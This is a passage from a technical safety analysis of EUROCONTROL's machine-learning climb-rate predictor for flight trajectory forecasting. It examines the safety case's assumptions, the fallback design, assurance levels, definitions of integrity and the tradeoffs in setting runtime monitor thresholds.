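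The method first merges near-duplicate records. It then gives wide curves to anchors with close neighbours and narrow ones to isolated anchors, so that little of the space around a stray record counts as inside the domain. If the developer has examples known to lie outside the domain, the method narrows the most influential curves until the affinity at those points drops below a chosen limit. Finally, it sets the membership threshold using records held back from the construction. With a budget of 10 per cent, the threshold should exclude at most about one in ten future conditions that resemble the recorded ones.

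Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the same type of collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 anchors for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. They already knew the correct domain, so they could check the method's answers on a million generated conditions. Precision stayed above 0.99, so almost every condition the method accepted belonged to the domain. At the threshold for a 10 per cent budget, recall was 0.592 for the vertical part and 0.461 for the horizontal part, so the method rejected about four in ten valid conditions for the vertical part and more than half for the horizontal part.

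These rejection rates are consistent with the 10 per cent budget, because the budget applies to conditions like those in the records, and many of the generated conditions lay in parts of the domain that the records don't cover. The method tends to reject inputs where data are sparse. If every rejection sends a flight to the fallback calculation, a 10 per cent budget would mean about 3,000 fallback calculations on a day with 30,000 flights, even if nothing had changed.

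The usual simple alternative is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. In a separate test, the team removed a region from the vertical data and measured how many points from that region each method wrongly accepted. The hull accepted 54.7 per cent and the new method accepted 4.2 per cent, which fell to 0.55 per cent when the team supplied points from the region as examples to exclude.

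Christensen and colleagues caution that their domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. They haven't tested it with conditions that shift between development and use, or with mislabelled records. The method also measures distances between continuous quantities, so in the climb-and-descent module it suits latitude but not aircraft registration, because the distance between two registrations has no meaning. The basic version compares every query with every anchor. With 370 million anchors and 100 requests per second, it would make 37 billion comparisons a second, so EUROCONTROL would need a much smaller set of anchors or a faster search.

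Neither DLR method removes the problem of novelties. Recorded data can reveal an unexpected combination of flight level and aircraft type, but not the effect of passenger numbers if nobody recorded them.

### Assumptions hidden in the training data

EUROCONTROL's choices about the climb-and-descent data imply assumptions that its published case doesn't list as such. The data run from January 2018 to September 2020, so they include the spring of 2020, when the pandemic grounded most airline flights in Europe. The aircraft that still flew were often lighter, and controllers probably interrupted fewer climbs. The network receives the day of the year but not the year, so it can't distinguish a flight in April 2019 from one in April 2020. Using it therefore assumes that future conditions will resemble a mix of those years.

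A random test sample from the same 33 months can't show whether this assumption holds. The three days of replayed traffic provide a little evidence. According to EASA, the network lowered the average of the network measure by 6.06 per cent on 10 August 2020 and by 5.54 per cent on 14 February, both within the training period. On 18 December, nearly three months after that period ended, the improvement was 4.60 per cent. A gradual loss of accuracy would produce this pattern, but so could ordinary differences between days, and three days are too few to tell which.

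The choice of inputs adds further assumptions. EUROCONTROL began with about 40 candidates, including the standard departure and arrival routes and the number of the current AIRAC cycle, the 28-day schedule on which states publish airspace changes. The final ten inputs include neither the routes nor the cycle number. If a control centre redesigns its departure routes, the network receives the same inputs as before and predicts climbs for the old routes.

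The network identifies airports by latitude and longitude, which worked better in EUROCONTROL's trials than encoding their names. It can therefore make predictions for a new airport, but these rely on what it learned from airports nearby. For example, Berlin Brandenburg opened beside the old Schönefeld airport in October 2020, a month after the training data ended, and took over the airlines that had used Tegel, across the city. The training data would have included the airlines, the aircraft types and the location, but few of the combinations.

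Registrations change constantly as airlines add new aircraft and sell old ones. In EUROCONTROL's permutation test for climb, registration scored about 15,200, compared with 95,200 for aircraft type and 494,500 for flight level. An unknown registration may therefore do little harm on average, but the test could understate the importance of registration. It used the larger set of candidate inputs, so aircraft type and airline, which a registration largely determines, were still available when the registration was scrambled.

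Using the older method's climb rate as an input assumes that the method's calculation won't change. If EUROCONTROL corrected the BADA figures for an aircraft type, the older method would improve, but the network would receive different climb rates from those it had learned to adjust.

Filtering the data created assumptions that input checks can't test. EUROCONTROL left yo-yo flights out of the training data, but nobody knows before departure which flights will be yo-yo flights, so the Network Manager can't screen them out of the inputs. It can only count them afterwards and check that their share stays small.

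The printed cut-off for unrealistic climb rates, 1,000 feet per minute, looks like an error. Without the true figure, readers cannot tell whether the roughly 400,000 samples that EUROCONTROL removed were all radar errors or included real climbs by light, powerful aircraft. EASA's sample counts are also inconsistent. It gives the size of the data set as 370 million samples and the test set as 5 per cent of that, or 25 million, but 5 per cent of 370 million is 18.5 million. Rounding or a later cleaning step may explain the difference, but a provider that wants to use the training data as a bound needs an exact record of that data.

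### When the software replaces an invalid input

EASA doesn't say which values EUROCONTROL chose for the module's library to substitute for invalid inputs. The mean serves as an example here because EASA mentions it, in its general advice on preparing training data, as the usual substitute for a missing value.

Suppose a flight leaves London for a new airport in Asia that isn't yet in the module's tables. The library replaces the missing coordinates with those of the average destination, which for the Network Manager's traffic is probably somewhere in Europe. The network has learned to associate distant destinations with heavy fuel loads and slow climbs. Because it receives the inputs for a short flight, it predicts a climb rate of 2,400 feet per minute instead of 1,600. Both rates are plausible, so Curtain's validity check would probably accept either. A climb of 25,000 feet takes 10.4 minutes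 at the higher rate and 15.6 minutes at the lower one. At a ground speed of 360 knots, the difference puts the predicted top of the climb about 31 nautical miles from where it should be.

The library had detected the problem before it made the prediction. If it had returned an error, Curtain could have used the fallback calculation, which looks up a rate in the BADA tables and doesn't need the destination's coordinates. Instead, the library substituted a value, which hid the failure from Curtain. EASA's account of the library mentions no flag marking predictions that use a substituted value.

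A change in a data feed's format could make the same field invalid on thousands of flights at once, and the resulting errors might all be in the same direction. A monitor placed after the step that substitutes other values for the invalid ones would detect no out-of-range inputs. If the archive stored the substitutes, the next training set would include them as real data, making them inliers in EASA's sense.

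For a newly delivered aircraft of a familiar type and airline, replacing the unknown registration with a typical value may well give a better forecast than BADA. The provider should decide field by field whether to allow replacement, using tests that blank out known values and measure the added error. Whatever the provider decides, the module should return a flag with every affected prediction and count the replacements for each field.

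### A worked set of assumptions

The table below applies the five-part form to the climb-and-descent module. EUROCONTROL has published no such list, so the owners are suggestions and the bounds are illustrative. The owner is whoever must respond when a value crosses its bound, even if someone else caused the change.

| Assumption | Justification | Owner | Observable sign | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
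| Flight plans give the correct airline, type and registration | The Network Manager checks plans before accepting them | Flight planning team | Share of predictions with an invalid or replaced value, by field | 0.5% a day for any field |
| The network can do without weather inputs | EUROCONTROL built wind features from UK Met Office forecasts, then left them out | NM Lab | Extra climb-time error on days with strong winds | 0.5 minutes |
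| The older climb-rate calculation stays as it was in training | BADA is a static database | BADA maintainers | Average change in rate on a fixed set of test flights | 1% |
| Few flights use aircraft types that are rare in the training data | Airlines renew their fleets gradually | NM Lab | Share of flights by types with under 1,000 training flights | 1% a month |
| Climbs from a new airport resemble those from its neighbours | None yet; tests with unknown airports were still to come | NM Lab | Share of its first 500 departures outside the two-minute tolerance | 5% |
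| Airspace changes alter few climbs | Most changes are local, and states publish them in advance | Airspace data team | Change in average signed error at each airport after a new AIRAC cycle | 0.5 minutes |
| Traffic resembles that of the training period | The data cover 33 months, most of them before the pandemic | Flow management team | Flights per day, and each aircraft group's share of them | 15,000 to 38,000 flights; 5 percentage points for any share |
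| Requests stay within the tested computing load | Load tests at 100 requests per second | Operations engineers | Peak requests per second | 80 |
| Airlines keep their fuel and speed policies | Crews follow standing company procedures | Airline liaison officer | Change in average signed error for each airline over 30 days | 1 minute |
| Users still notice and report unrealistic trajectories | Their procedures have not changed | Network Manager's duty team | Share of deliberately planted errors that users report in exercises | At least 80% |

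EUROCONTROL could turn the assumption about the older calculation into a requirement, because it maintains BADA. It could keep a frozen copy of the BADA tables for the network's input and update only the tables used by the fallback. It can't do the same for fuel policies, which airlines can change without announcing it. The first sign of a change would probably be a run of errors in one direction.

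The assumption about users needs closer scrutiny. The Network Manager's existing safety support case makes assumptions about what users do when a service degrades. Krastev finds that the change doesn't affect them, because they don't depend on how the software calculates a trajectory. But users can act only on errors they notice. People who have worked with BADA for years may recognise its typical mistakes but miss the AI model's, which may look different.

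## The assumptions in EUROCONTROL's published case, tested one by one

The three assumptions in EUROCONTROL's published case came from a search for ways the changed software could fail. Krastev numbers them A-01 (exhausted computing resources), A-02 (runs of wrong predictions) and A-03 (loss of the fallback calculation). Each assumption excludes a kind of failure from the argument, so testing it means asking whether that failure could still happen.

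### From possible failures to 18 requirements

The project team used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard method in which analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace how each failure affects users. In one example, the AI module returns a climb rate that is far too high, Curtain accepts it, the trajectory enters an upper sector too early, and a flow manager sees a predicted overload that won't happen. The team then held guided brainstorming sessions to look for the causes of each failure. Six people took part between November 2020 and January 2021, including a senior safety expert, a system architect and the manager of the NM Lab.

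They examined only the components that the change adds or affects, and only failures they considered credible. They found no new degraded modes, but concluded that failures could trigger six that the Network Manager had already defined, two for each service:

| Service | Wrong output (integrity) | Loss of service (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | Incorrect or partial flight plan data | Total interruption of IFPS |
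| Flow and capacity management | Incorrect demand data, balancing or helpdesk support | Total interruption of ETFMS |
| Transponder codes | Incorrect code assignment | Total interruption of the code service |

To control these, Krastev sets 18 requirements. Six cover recognising a bad prediction and replacing it. Four cover software quality, including tests of TensorFlow, the machine-learning library that runs the network. Three guard against overload by requiring load tests, an alarm for slow predictions, and monitoring of memory, disk space and processors. The remaining five describe what the module and Curtain must do when nothing fails, such as generalising to new flights.

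Only one of the 18, the requirement for a fallback calculation, is meant to counter all six degraded modes, so the case depends heavily on it. The team also noted what users could do to limit the effects of a failure, but made the cautious choice not to count this in the case's favour.

### Where integrity ends and availability begins

Krastev counts a failure against integrity if it affects one or a few trajectories, and against availability if it affects "several to many or all". He doesn't put a number on "several". Counting widespread failures against availability is reasonable, because users who can't trust most of a service's output have in effect lost the service.

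The case has no proper place for a service that is running but wrong about many flights. Suppose 300 of the day's 30,000 flights have badly wrong climb rates while every system keeps running. Three hundred is more than a few, so the rule classes this as an availability failure. But all three availability modes are total interruptions, and nothing has stopped. The best-fitting description is "incorrect demand data", which Krastev lists under integrity.

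This gap would be harmless if wrong predictions only ever occurred singly or in very small numbers, which is assumption A-02. The line depends on that assumption to keep wrong predictions on the integrity side.

### A-02: wrong predictions for different flights, one after another

Krastev writes that, by design, "consecutive incorrect rate prediction for different flights cannot occur". Taken literally, this is false even for an excellent predictor. Suppose one prediction in 1,000 is wrong and errors are independent, so that an error on one flight makes an error on the next no more likely. The chance that the predictions for two given consecutive flights are both wrong is then 1 in a million. With 30,000 flights a day, that happens about once a month.

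Longer runs are another matter. The chance of five in a row is

(1/1,000)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵,

which at the same traffic level means once in about 90 million years. If "cannot occur" means that long runs are too unlikely to plan for, A-02 is a sensible assumption for independent errors.

Errors in a learned component usually have shared causes, though. Suppose an airline introduces an aircraft type that was absent from the network's training data and makes 30 flights a day. If the network gets every one of them wrong, the overall error rate is 30 in 30,000, which is again 1 in 1,000. But after one error on this type, the probability that its next five flights will also be wrong is 1, rather than the 10⁻¹⁵ expected if errors were independent.

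The same effect shows up in daily totals. Suppose the traffic consists of 1,000 groups of 30 similar flights, and each day the network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all the flights in any given group wrong. The long-run average is still 30 wrong flights a day, but there would be 60 or more on about one day in four, compared with roughly one day in a million if errors were independent.

Another problem with A-02 is that it rules out errors on consecutive flights, but errors matter to a flow manager when the flights meet in the same airspace. If the 30 flights of the new type are scattered at random through the day's departures, the chance that any two are consecutive is only about 3 per cent, so on most days A-02 would hold even if the network was wrong about all 30. If 12 of them leave one airport within an hour and all climb more slowly than predicted, the forecast for an upper sector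 could be 12 aircraft too high, in a sector that can take perhaps 40. Krastev links A-02 to incorrect flight plan data and incorrect transponder codes, but not to incorrect demand data, where a cluster like this would probably do the most harm.

There is some evidence that errors cluster by aircraft type. In *On the Generalization Properties of Deep Learning for Aircraft Fuel Flow Estimation*, Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 64 aircraft types and tested it on 37 others, with 1,000 flights for each type. The average error was below 1 per cent for types in the training data and between 2 and 10 per cent for unfamiliar types that resembled them. These figures don't apply to climb rates, because the network predicted fuel flow and the "true" values came from the BADA model rather than from onboard measurements.

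Their network also had the advantage of receiving physical characteristics such as wingspan and engine thrust, so it could treat a new aircraft type like a similar known one. EUROCONTROL's climb network identifies the type only by a number. It also receives the older method's climb rate, which would provide some information about a new type, but only if BADA already had suitable figures.

### Whether testing would have found such errors

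Krastev justifies A-02 by saying that development and integration tests will identify successive errors "due to AI design issues" and that the team will then improve the model. The strength of this justification depends on what the tests contain.

EUROCONTROL's main test set was a random 5 per cent of the archived samples. EASA shows plots of predicted against recorded climb rates for all the test data, and the network's predictions scatter much less than BADA's. EASA also considers the test set large enough to give a statistically valid result, which is surely true for the average error on familiar traffic.

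A random test set contains hardly any unfamiliar aircraft. If the test set takes 5% of the samples and an aircraft type has k samples in the archive, the chance that all of them land in the test set, leaving none for training, is 0.05ᵏ. For two samples that is 1 in 400. A single climb produces several samples, so even a type that flew once would almost certainly appear in the training data too. Making the test set larger wouldn't help. Jarry and colleagues avoided this problem by holding back whole aircraft types, and EUROCONTROL could do the same with types, airports or months.

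The replayed days are closer to real use because the network ran inside ETFMS. Gheorghe explains that the team chose two of them to cover a cold day and a hot day, since temperature affects the pressure readings from which aircraft derive their altitude. The cold day, 14 February, also had the heaviest traffic of 2020. The team therefore varied the conditions, but not in a way that would test A-02.

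An average taken over a whole day would also hide a cluster. Suppose BADA's error is 1 unit on each of 30,000 flights. The network cuts it to 0.94 on all but 30 flights of a new type, where its error is 10 units. The network's total is

29,970 × 0.94 + 30 × 10 = 28,472,

which is 5.1 per cent below BADA's 30,000. Without the new type, the improvement would have been 6 per cent. Both results fall within the 4.6 to 6.1 per cent that EUROCONTROL measured, so nobody looking at those averages could tell whether a small group of flights had become ten times worse. The maximum deviation fell on the December day too, by 8.5 per cent, which is mildly reassuring about gross errors if the maximum refers to single flights.

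The testing that Krastev relies on to justify A-02 did not yet include robustness tests with unknown airports and aircraft types. These cases are the most likely to produce a run of errors, so they are the most obvious way for A-02 to fail.

EUROCONTROL has set more demanding tests elsewhere. Its COAST service trains models that help controllers space aircraft by time on final approach, and EASA's guidance reproduces the requirements. Under one of them, no more than 1 per cent of aircraft pairs may be closer in time than the closest 1 per cent were in light wind under the older, distance-based rules. Developers must check the limits on the whole test set and on subsets of it, including the most common types of following aircraft. They must also investigate the cases where the learned model differs most from a physics-based one. Spacing on final approach bears directly on safety, so it deserves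 more effort than a flow forecast. Still, once the test data exist, breaking the errors down by aircraft type takes little work. It would show whether errors cluster among common types, though not among types too rare to appear in the data.

Even perfect tests before release would leave part of A-02 unsupported, because its justification covers only design issues. A new aircraft type, a redesigned departure route or a changed data format can cause a run of errors in a network that had no fault when EUROCONTROL tested it. Krastev lists ten requirements to add permanently to the Network Manager's baseline safety support case, the standing argument for its existing services. They include "adequate tests" of the module but not the requirement to verify generalisation on real flight plans, so none of them requires repeating that check when the traffic changes.

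Krastev could fairly write "will be identified" as a plan, since the project was exploratory and the evidence was still to come. But the document presents this plan as a reason to accept the assumption as correct and valid, and concludes that the assessment is "valid and complete". Recording A-02 as an open claim, with the tests that would settle it, would have been more accurate.

BADA can also produce clustered errors. If its figures for one aircraft type are wrong, every flight of that type gets a poor climb-rate prediction, and the Network Manager has worked with such errors for years. An engineer who finds the fault can correct the entry for that type without changing the others, whereas retraining a neural network to fix one type may change its predictions for all the others.

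The Network Manager could make part of A-02 true by design. If Curtain sent every aircraft type with fewer than, say, 1,000 training flights to the fallback calculation, an unfamiliar type could no longer cause a run of network errors. For the rest of A-02, a numerical claim would be easier to defend than "cannot occur", such as that no aircraft type, airline or airport with at least 20 flights a day has more than 10 per cent of them outside the tolerance.

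### A-01: exhausted resources affect the whole system

A-01 assumes that a shortage of computing resources will affect Curtain and other processes as well as the AI module because, according to Krastev, they all use the same disk, memory and processors. This is a pessimistic assumption, whereas those in safety arguments tend to be optimistic, and the design supports it well. It means the team does not have to analyse a shortage that affects only the new module.

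A-01 covers the consequences of a shortage but does not cover how likely one is. The network is small. Its half a million weights, at four bytes each, take up 2 megabytes, and according to EASA the servers have 1.5 terabytes of memory. Each prediction needs about half a million multiplications, so 100 predictions a second need about 50 million, a light load for one modern processor core.

A fault in the surrounding software is a more likely cause. If the library failed to release one kilobyte of memory after each prediction, it would lose 360 megabytes an hour at 100 predictions a second. Engineers might not notice that in an hour-long load test, but the loss would reach 8.6 gigabytes in a day, and a virtual machine with 64 gigabytes would run out in about a week.

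Running several copies of the software would give little protection. ETFMS assigns each flight to one of several profiler processes, using a formula that spreads the load evenly, so profilers that started together would lose memory at about the same rate and fail at about the same time. Because each flight belongs to one profiler, another copy doesn't automatically take over a failed profiler's flights.

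Load tests lasting several days would catch a leak like this, and so would the resource monitoring that Krastev requires. He leaves both, along with the alarm for slow predictions, off his list of permanent requirements. The Network Manager may already monitor its existing systems this way, but the case should include this, because these requirements are what make the event in A-01 unlikely.

### A-03: the fallback calculation cannot fail for all flights

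Krastev assumes in A-03 that Curtain can't lose its alternative calculation for all flights at once, because this is a legacy function that has worked for years. A long record is evidence that such a loss is unlikely. Under a simple statistical rule, n days without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the daily chance of failure is below about 3/n. For 3,000 days, a little over eight years, the limit is 1 in 1,000 per day. That limit is low, but it doesn't show that the loss can't happen, and it applies only if future days resemble past ones.

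The old calculation's years in service don't fully show that it will work as the fallback, because it didn't share a process with a neural network then. If the neural network's library crashes, Curtain crashes too, including the fallback, which is part of it. If a call to the library never returns, Curtain may wait forever and not reach the fallback. EUROCONTROL also connected ETFMS's Ada code to the library through a C interface. Ada programs normally check for mistakes such as writing outside a table, but those checks don't cover code written in C. A memory error in the library could therefore corrupt the fallback's data without stopping the program.

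A-01 and A-03 also conflict. If exhausted resources bring down Curtain, as Krastev assumes in A-01, then Curtain can't compute an alternative for any flight, which he rules out in A-03. The two are consistent only if A-03 means that Curtain's fallback won't fail for every flight while Curtain is running normally. Krastev may well have intended this, because he links A-03 only to wrong flight plan data and wrong transponder codes, not to the total interruptions. A-03 is believable in that narrower sense.

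But the narrower meaning weakens another part of the case. Krastev lists the fallback as a protection against all six degraded modes, including the three total interruptions. The fallback can prevent an interruption if the module returns an error code or answers too slowly, but not if the interruption begins with a crash in the process that the module and the fallback share. EASA's argument has the same weakness. EASA argues that the system is resilient because the older calculation would continue if the network proved unreliable, which is true only if the network fails without damaging its host.

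Krastev also reports no effect on common-cause failures (single events that disable several things at once). The baseline case covers failures only at the level of whole processes, such as the profiler, not the components inside them. A crash in the new module therefore adds no new kind of event to that analysis, but it could make an existing one, the loss of a profiler, more frequent.

EUROCONTROL had good reason to reject a separate server, but EASA doesn't discuss the intermediate option of running the module as a separate process on the same machine and exchanging data through shared memory. This would be slower than a direct call but much faster than a network connection. Curtain could stop waiting after a fixed time and use BADA, and it would keep running if the module crashed. The operating system could also cap the module's memory, which would remove much of the problem in A-01. EUROCONTROL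 could measure the extra delay to see whether it would be acceptable.

The two methods share inputs as well as a process. The climb rate from the older calculation is one of the network's ten inputs, so when that calculation fails for a flight, the network loses an important input and Curtain loses its fallback. Suppose the network's prediction is unusable on 1 flight in 1,000 and the fallback fails on 1 in 10,000. If these failures are independent, both occur on 1 flight in 10 million, or about one flight every 11 months. If one fallback failure in ten also makes the network's prediction unusable, both occur on 1 flight in 100,000, or about one flight every three days. A new aircraft type is a likely cause of joint failure, because it may be missing from both the BADA tables and the training data.

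### What software assurance level 4 covers

Krastev requires the module to comply with software assurance level 4, the level that applies to IFPS and ETFMS. An assurance level describes how rigorously an organisation checks software from the decision to produce it until its retirement, according to EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATM/ANS.OR* (2019).

EUROCONTROL's *Recommendations for ANS Software* (2005) explains the levels, which run from 1 (the strictest) to 4 (the lightest). At level 4, the people checking the software can treat it as a black box and test it against its requirements, and they needn't be independent of the developers. Level 3 adds a check of how the main components fit together, level 2 adds a check of the source code, and level 1 adds a check of the executable program.

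The level depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be and how likely those effects are once the software has failed. In EUROCONTROL's example, a car's navigation system needs only level 4 if it gives directions to a driver who is watching the road, but level 1 if it steers a car whose occupants can't see out. By this reasoning, level 4 is plausible for the climb-and-descent module, because its predictions affect aircraft only through the decisions of flow managers and controllers.

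EASA's rules on dependent components lead to the same level. If one failure can disable several components, all of them must meet the level of the most critical one. Under A-01, this applies to the module and Curtain, so the module must meet at least the level set for ETFMS. That level is the lowest of the four, so the dependence requires no extra checking by EUROCONTROL.

It is less clear who has judged the possible effects of the new module. Under EASA's 2019 guidance, the level should reflect the worst credible effect, as assessed by the air traffic services provider that uses the service. In EASA's *Development Assurance for Software or Hardware* (2024), a set of answers about equipment approval, the developer anticipates a level and the provider chooses equipment that suits its own safety assessment. But no air traffic services provider has to assess this change, so the module takes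 its level from systems that were classified without it.

Under EASA's guidance, the evidence for Level 4 should show that the software meets its requirements for function, timing, capacity, accuracy, use of resources, and behaviour under overload or abnormal conditions. Tests could show, for example, that the module handles 100 requests a second, returns the right error codes and doesn't leak memory. If the normal process can't be applied to existing software, as is probably the case with TensorFlow, EASA allows other support, such as a protective architecture, service experience or monitoring. Running TensorFlow inside Curtain's process gives up much of the protection that architecture could have provided.

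The main gap for the trained model is in the accuracy requirement. The software only has to improve on BADA "in general", so it can pass every level 4 test and still be wrong about every flight of one aircraft type. EUROCONTROL's recommendations also forbid deriving a failure rate from the level, so compliance can't support a claim of "cannot occur" or even "1 in 1,000".

A stricter level would help less than it does with ordinary software. A neural network's source code mostly multiplies and adds, and a reviewer could find it flawless without learning anything about how the network treats a new aircraft, because that depends on the weights. EUROCONTROL's recommendations count configuration data as part of the software, so the weights probably fall under level 4 too. But a tester can check BADA's figures for each aircraft type in turn, while the network's output depends on ten inputs in combination,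 and there are far too many combinations to test one by one.

EUROCAE's *Guidelines for ANS Software Safety Assurance* (2009), the industry standard for conventional software that replaced EUROCONTROL's recommendations, also does not cover the safety arguments that use the evidence. An organisation could follow the standard in full and still have to explain why a run of wrong predictions is unlikely.

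EASA developed learning assurance for the parts of a system that come from data. It covers how developers collect and divide the data, train the model, and test its accuracy and robustness. Krastev requires it for the module. EASA reports that EUROCONTROL has carried out most of the activities, but not the robustness tests.

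## Integrity: wrong predictions and how they are detected

Tests before release will miss some wrong predictions, whatever assurance level the software meets. The Network Manager therefore has to detect wrong climb rates while the service is running and find out afterwards how many it missed. Krastev discusses both tasks under "integrity", a term with several meanings in aviation.

### What integrity means

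Krastev defines service integrity as the overall "completeness, accuracy and consistency of the service output" over a specified period. A missing flight plan and a wrong climb rate both count against it. Because the definition covers only the output, an error counts whatever its cause, even if users were warned about it.

Integrity in satellite navigation depends on timely warnings. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's online reference work, defines it as the trust that users can place in the information, including the system's ability to warn them in time when they shouldn't use it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets an alert limit, the largest error allowed without a warning, and a time to alert, the longest permitted delay before the warning. An error doesn't count as an integrity failure if the warning arrives in time. For one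 kind of en-route flight, Navipedia lists an alert limit of 4 nautical miles and a time to alert of five minutes. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* reports that EGNOS, the European system that corrects GPS signals, meets a six-second limit suitable for precision approaches.

A receiver in flight can't measure its true error, so it calculates a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed only very rarely. When that bound is larger than the alert limit, the system counts as unavailable for the operation. A climb forecast could work the same way, with a margin of error for each flight and a warning when the margin is too wide. The warning could be slower, because a flow manager planning three hours ahead can probably wait ten minutes for it. EGNOS also has a slower channel, through which its operator proposes notices to pilots within two hours of an unscheduled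 event, according to the European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024).

Navipedia also distinguishes integrity from accuracy. Civil aviation usually measures accuracy at the 95th percentile of errors, and integrity at a percentile between 99.999 and 99.9999999. By that convention, a requirement that 95 per cent of climb times fall within two minutes concerns accuracy. It doesn't limit the errors in the other 5 per cent, so on a day with 30,000 flights, 1,500 predictions could be wrong by any amount over two minutes.

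In information security, integrity means protection against unauthorised changes. ICAO uses the term similarly for aeronautical data such as runway coordinates. ANAC's *integrity of aeronautical data*, a glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation agency, gives the ICAO definition as a degree of assurance that the data has not been lost or altered since its origination or an authorised amendment. Under this definition, a wrong coordinate still has integrity if every system copies it unchanged.

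The same failure can therefore count under one definition and not under another:

| Failure | Krastev | Satellite navigation | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A climb rate is 800 feet per minute too high, and users get no warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rate is just as wrong, but users get a warning in time | Yes | No | No |
| An intruder changes a stored rate from 2,000 to 1,990 feet per minute | No, if the error is within tolerance | No | Yes |

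The security assessment in EASA's worked example rates the climb-and-descent project "High" for integrity. "Integrity" here has its information-security meaning, and the rating covers only model development, where the threats include tampering with the training data. The rating indicates how much protection the data needs and does not measure whether the predicted climb rates are correct.

### From error code to fallback

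Krastev's requirements for catching a wrong prediction form a chain:

1. The AI module returns an error code if it can detect that its prediction is incorrect.
2. Curtain checks the predicted rate against a set of established criteria.
3. If the prediction fails, a rule determines when Curtain uses the alternative calculation.
4. Before release, engineers run a dedicated test to refine the threshold that separates valid predictions from invalid ones.

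Suppose the module predicts that an airliner will climb at 9,000 feet per minute and returns no error code. Curtain's upper limit is 6,000, so it rejects the rate and uses 2,200 from the BADA tables instead. Krastev leaves the criteria, the threshold and the replacement rule to be worked out. The rule must also cover the rest of the climb. If the network's rates for the altitude bands above and below are acceptable, Curtain could replace only the rejected rate or every rate in the climb, and the two choices would give different trajectories.

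Krastev links the validation check to wrong flight plan data, wrong demand data and wrong transponder codes, but links the fallback rule only to wrong flight plan data. This looks like an oversight, because rejecting a bad rate improves the demand forecast only if Curtain then replaces it with a better one.

The error code is probably the least reliable way to detect a wrong prediction. A module can easily report a missing input or a result that isn't a number. It is much harder for it to report that it has learned a wrong relationship, because it has no independent reference to check its output against. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reviews standard designs for aircraft systems and finds little evidence that learned components can diagnose their own errors. It suggests combining a backup with a separate monitor.

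### The runtime assurance pattern

Runtime assurance pairs a complex function that nobody can fully verify with a simpler, trusted monitor, which switches to a trusted alternative when something looks wrong. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, traces the idea from the Simplex architecture of 2001 to its later use in flight control and spacecraft. Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that it works well in aviation.

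EUROCONTROL's design has all the parts of the pattern. The network is the complex function, Curtain's check is the monitor, and the BADA calculation is the alternative. But the design doesn't meet two of the pattern's conditions. The monitor, the switch and the alternative need a higher level of assurance than the complex function, but Krastev requires only level 4 for the module, the same as for the systems around it. A failure of the complex function also must not be able to disable the monitor, but here both run in one process.

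For the most critical aircraft systems, the monitor must also detect every failure under all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt this is feasible for a learned function. A flow forecast doesn't need such a strict standard, because controllers still separate the aircraft. The Network Manager can accept a monitor that misses some errors, as long as it knows roughly how many the monitor misses.

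### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the service makes one important prediction for each of 30,000 flights and 1 per cent of them are wrong, meaning outside the agreed tolerance. That gives 300 wrong predictions and 29,700 good ones. Curtain's check catches 95 per cent of the wrong ones and falsely rejects 2 per cent of the good ones:

- wrong predictions caught: 300 × 0.95 = 285
- wrong predictions let through: 300 − 285 = 15
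- good predictions rejected: 29,700 × 0.02 = 594
- flights sent to the fallback: 285 + 594 = 879

About two-thirds of the flights on the fallback had a good prediction. Improving the network raises this proportion. If only 0.1 per cent of predictions were wrong, the same check would catch 28 or 29 of them and still reject 599 good ones, so about 95 per cent of its rejections would be mistakes.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) evaluates monitors with measures that correspond to these figures. Safety gain reflects the dangerous cases the monitor filters out (285 here), residual hazard reflects the dangerous cases it misses (15), and availability cost reflects the safe cases it wrongly rejects (594).

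None of these measures includes the errors of the fallback. Suppose BADA is wrong on 3 per cent of the flights that the network predicts well, and on 30 per cent of those it gets wrong, since a flight that is hard for one method is probably hard for the other. The table compares four settings on these illustrative figures:

| Check | Wrong predictions caught | Good predictions rejected | Wrong predictions let through | Flights on fallback | Wrong fallback rates | Total wrong |
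|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Loose | 80% | 0.5% | 60 | 389 | 76 | 136 |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 15 | 879 | 103 | 118 |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 3 | 6,237 | 267 | 270 |

The strict check lets through only three wrong predictions, yet users receive almost as many wrong rates as they would with no check. The test that sets the threshold should therefore run both methods on the same past flights and count the errors in whatever Curtain would have used. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on controlling AI systems with methods from operations research, recommends that operators also weigh detection delays and the workload of human reviewers. An engineer could look at a sample of 20 of the 879 daily rejections, which are too many to review in detail.

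A fixed threshold can also make a trajectory jump. Suppose Curtain rejects climb rates above 2,400 feet per minute for a certain aircraft type. The network predicts 2,390 for a flight, then 2,410 after a small update to the flight plan. Curtain then switches to BADA's 2,000. Over a climb of 25,000 feet, the switch adds about two minutes and moves the top of the climb by about 12 nautical miles at a ground speed of 360 knots. Because the Network Manager recalculates trajectories often, a flight near the threshold could switch back and forth, repeatedly entering and leaving a sector's forecast. Curtain could avoid this by keeping a flight on the fallback until the network's rate is well below the limit.

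### Why a plausible wrong value passes

A simple range check falls far short of catching 95 per cent of wrong predictions. Suppose aircraft of one type climb through a certain altitude band at 2,000 feet per minute on average, with a standard deviation of 400 and a bell-shaped distribution. Curtain accepts anything from 1,000 to 3,000, which covers almost 99 per cent of real climbs. Suppose also that the network's wrong predictions are all 500 feet per minute too high or too low. A prediction that is 500 too high falls outside the range only if the aircraft's true rate is above 2,500, which is true of about 11 per cent of flights. The same proportion applies to predictions that are 500 too low. The check therefore misses about 89 per cent of the wrong predictions.

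Narrowing the range doesn't help much, because the same climb rate, such as 2,400, may be correct for a lightly loaded aircraft and badly wrong for a full one of the same type. The range check shows only that an aircraft of that type could climb at that rate, and a network trained on real climbs will mostly predict rates that pass.

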